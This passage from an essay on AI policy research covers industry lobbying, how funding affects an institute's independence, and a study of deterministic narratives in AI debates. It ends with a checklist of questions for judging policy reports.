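Industry also spends heavily, and more directly on politics. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported that AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025. Before the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups don't have to reveal their donors. The report compares the effort with earlier ones by the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries.

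These totals aren't directly comparable with Coefficient's $400 million, because much of Coefficient's money pays for technical research. The industry is also divided. Groups with different AI backers spent against each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Critics of safety-minded donors accuse Anthropic's allies of spreading alarm, while critics of industry money count Anthropic among the companies buying influence. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The subjects included export controls and safety standards, which policy institutes also advise on.

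It is hard to say which way a tie to Anthropic would bias an institute, because strict safety rules would cost the company money but might cost smaller rivals more. A reader can avoid guessing at motives by asking whether the funder would gain or lose from each recommendation. Advice that would clearly hurt the funder deserves some extra trust, while advice that would help it may still be right but needs evidence from someone the funder doesn't pay.

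### What makes an institute independent

CSET publishes a list of its donors and sets its own research agenda. Disclosure lets readers look for a conflict but leaves the institute just as dependent on its funder. Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, argues that independence must come from legal and financial arrangements. His best example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about users' posts. Meta paid $280 million into a trust for the board and can't take it back. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely fund, has no such protection, and he thinks depending on those companies' goodwill pushes it towards consensus.

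An institute can lose its independence to its host university as well as to its funders. Oxford froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising in 2020 and closed the institute in 2024, although donors were still willing to fund it. The institute blamed friction with the university's administration.

Wallsten wants AI companies to endow a new research institute with $250 million, on terms that give donors no board seats, no veto and no way to get the money back. The companies then couldn't threaten to withdraw support. He admits they would still have influence at the start, because an institute's founders choose its first board and so affect whom it hires.

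### Whether stories narrow the options

A report can be free of conflicts of interest and still consider too few options. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, compares how three texts, each from a different camp, describe the future, society, technology and people's power to change course. MIRI's *The Problem* warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* celebrates growth, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on present injustice.

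Oldenburg and Papyshev found the same pattern in texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. Each text presents a future as nearly certain unless people adopt the author's remedy. MIRI's remedy is a global "off switch", Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is organised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this determinism and think it has spread to governments. They cite the EU's practice of sorting AI systems into risk categories in advance and the American use of computing power as a measure of danger. They would rather have governments run small trials, keep records of actual harms, compensate victims and revise the rules as they learn.

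The charge of determinism is weaker than it sounds. Every policy recommendation includes a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, and a doctor who says an infection will kill a patient if untreated isn't a fatalist. The better criticism is that each text offers only two futures. The study leaves open whether this narrows policy. It covers one text per camp, so it can't show that the camps as a whole think this way, and its authors say they haven't established how such ideas reach policymakers.

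Other evidence is mixed. *Europe 2031* seems to have shifted discussion among European officials within weeks, so a story can narrow a debate. But IAPS compared nine visions and CFG used five scenarios, a wide range by the standards of most policy work. Even a wide range can leave something out. DAIR's most distinctive idea is that people may refuse to build a harmful system even when the technology works. MIRI applies a similar idea to superintelligence, but advisers on frontier AI seldom apply it to ordinary products such as surveillance software, because those products fall outside their subject. In CSET's sample, only the civil society plan proposed banning particular uses of AI.

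The alternative, learning from actual harms, works only if the government survives them. *The Stories We Govern By* says officials can treat worst cases as hypotheses to test, as American nuclear regulators do when they estimate the risk of rare accidents and update the rules after real ones. But it concedes that an AI catastrophe might leave no second chance, and it does not settle whether the nuclear comparison holds. Its approach therefore suits harms that people can recover from, and officials still need forecasts to judge which harms those are.

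### Whether the field lacks basic concepts

Wallsten makes a more radical criticism. He thinks analysts of AI lack the basic concepts that made nuclear strategy possible. In the 15 years or so after 1948, researchers at RAND and elsewhere developed ideas such as second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack) and crisis stability (a state in which neither side gains by attacking first). Governments could then see, for example, why protecting missiles from attack might make war less likely. He argues that AI policy has no equivalent "strategic grammar" and that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings: giving systems the right goals, testing them for dangerous abilities, making products reliable and designing institutions.

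He wants an institute of 14 resident scholars, with a budget of about $12 million a year, to spend a decade or more on the problem. It would study when competition between developers makes AI safer, whether partial inspections can support an agreement, and which government measures have worked.

Part of his diagnosis is clearly right. In RAND's games, officials gave different advice because they meant different things by AGI, and forecasts for 2027 and 2050 were about different milestones. But the field already has concepts, and its larger problem is that they haven't been tested and shared. Theories of victory, safety cases, if-then commitments and deterrence by sabotage are all attempts at a strategic grammar. Researchers debating sabotage have even found a limit of the nuclear vocabulary, which fits AI projects poorly because they become dangerous gradually.

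Wallsten acknowledges the weaknesses of his precedent. RAND's analysts assumed that people behave rationally, which contributed to disastrous mistakes in Vietnam, and their mathematics suited a contest between two powers. Nobody knows whether nuclear deterrence would have become stable without the analysts. He also says AI may be too diffuse for any such theory, and that rules may have to develop piecemeal, as they did for the internet.

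His assumption that the institute wouldn't need access to companies' models deserves more doubt than he gives it. He reasons that nuclear strategists didn't need uranium, but they knew roughly how much a bomb could destroy and how fast it could arrive. The comparable quantity for AI is how much it speeds up AI research, and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies range from almost nothing to a factor of four. Scholars without access to the companies would have to build their theory on that range.

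The other assumption is about time, which CSET's method leaves out. Under Wallsten's plan, an institute that opened in 2027 would reach full size and produce its basic frameworks in its fourth or fifth year, 2030 or 2031. In their November 2026 update, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. On that forecast, the main decisions would come before the frameworks were ready. On a forecast of 2050, the institute would have plenty of time. It is still a cheap bet, at about 3 per cent of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, but governments shouldn't postpone other measures while they wait for the results.

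Wallsten also proposes a test that few institutes apply to themselves. An institute should close or be redesigned if its research hasn't informed a single decision after five years, and outsiders with no stake in its survival should make that judgement.

### Questions to ask of any report

1. What should happen, who should do it, with what tools and by when?
2. What has to be true for this to work, and which of those claims would ruin the whole proposal if it were false?
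3. Which claims has someone tested, and which are forecasts?
4. What would the measure cost if the forecast were wrong, and could a government undo it?
5. Do the authors use words such as "AGI" and "safety" in the same sense as the sources they cite?
6. Who funds the institute, and would the funder gain or lose from this recommendation?
7. Which option would the authors' strongest critic have added?
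8. What evidence would change the authors' minds, and is anyone collecting it?
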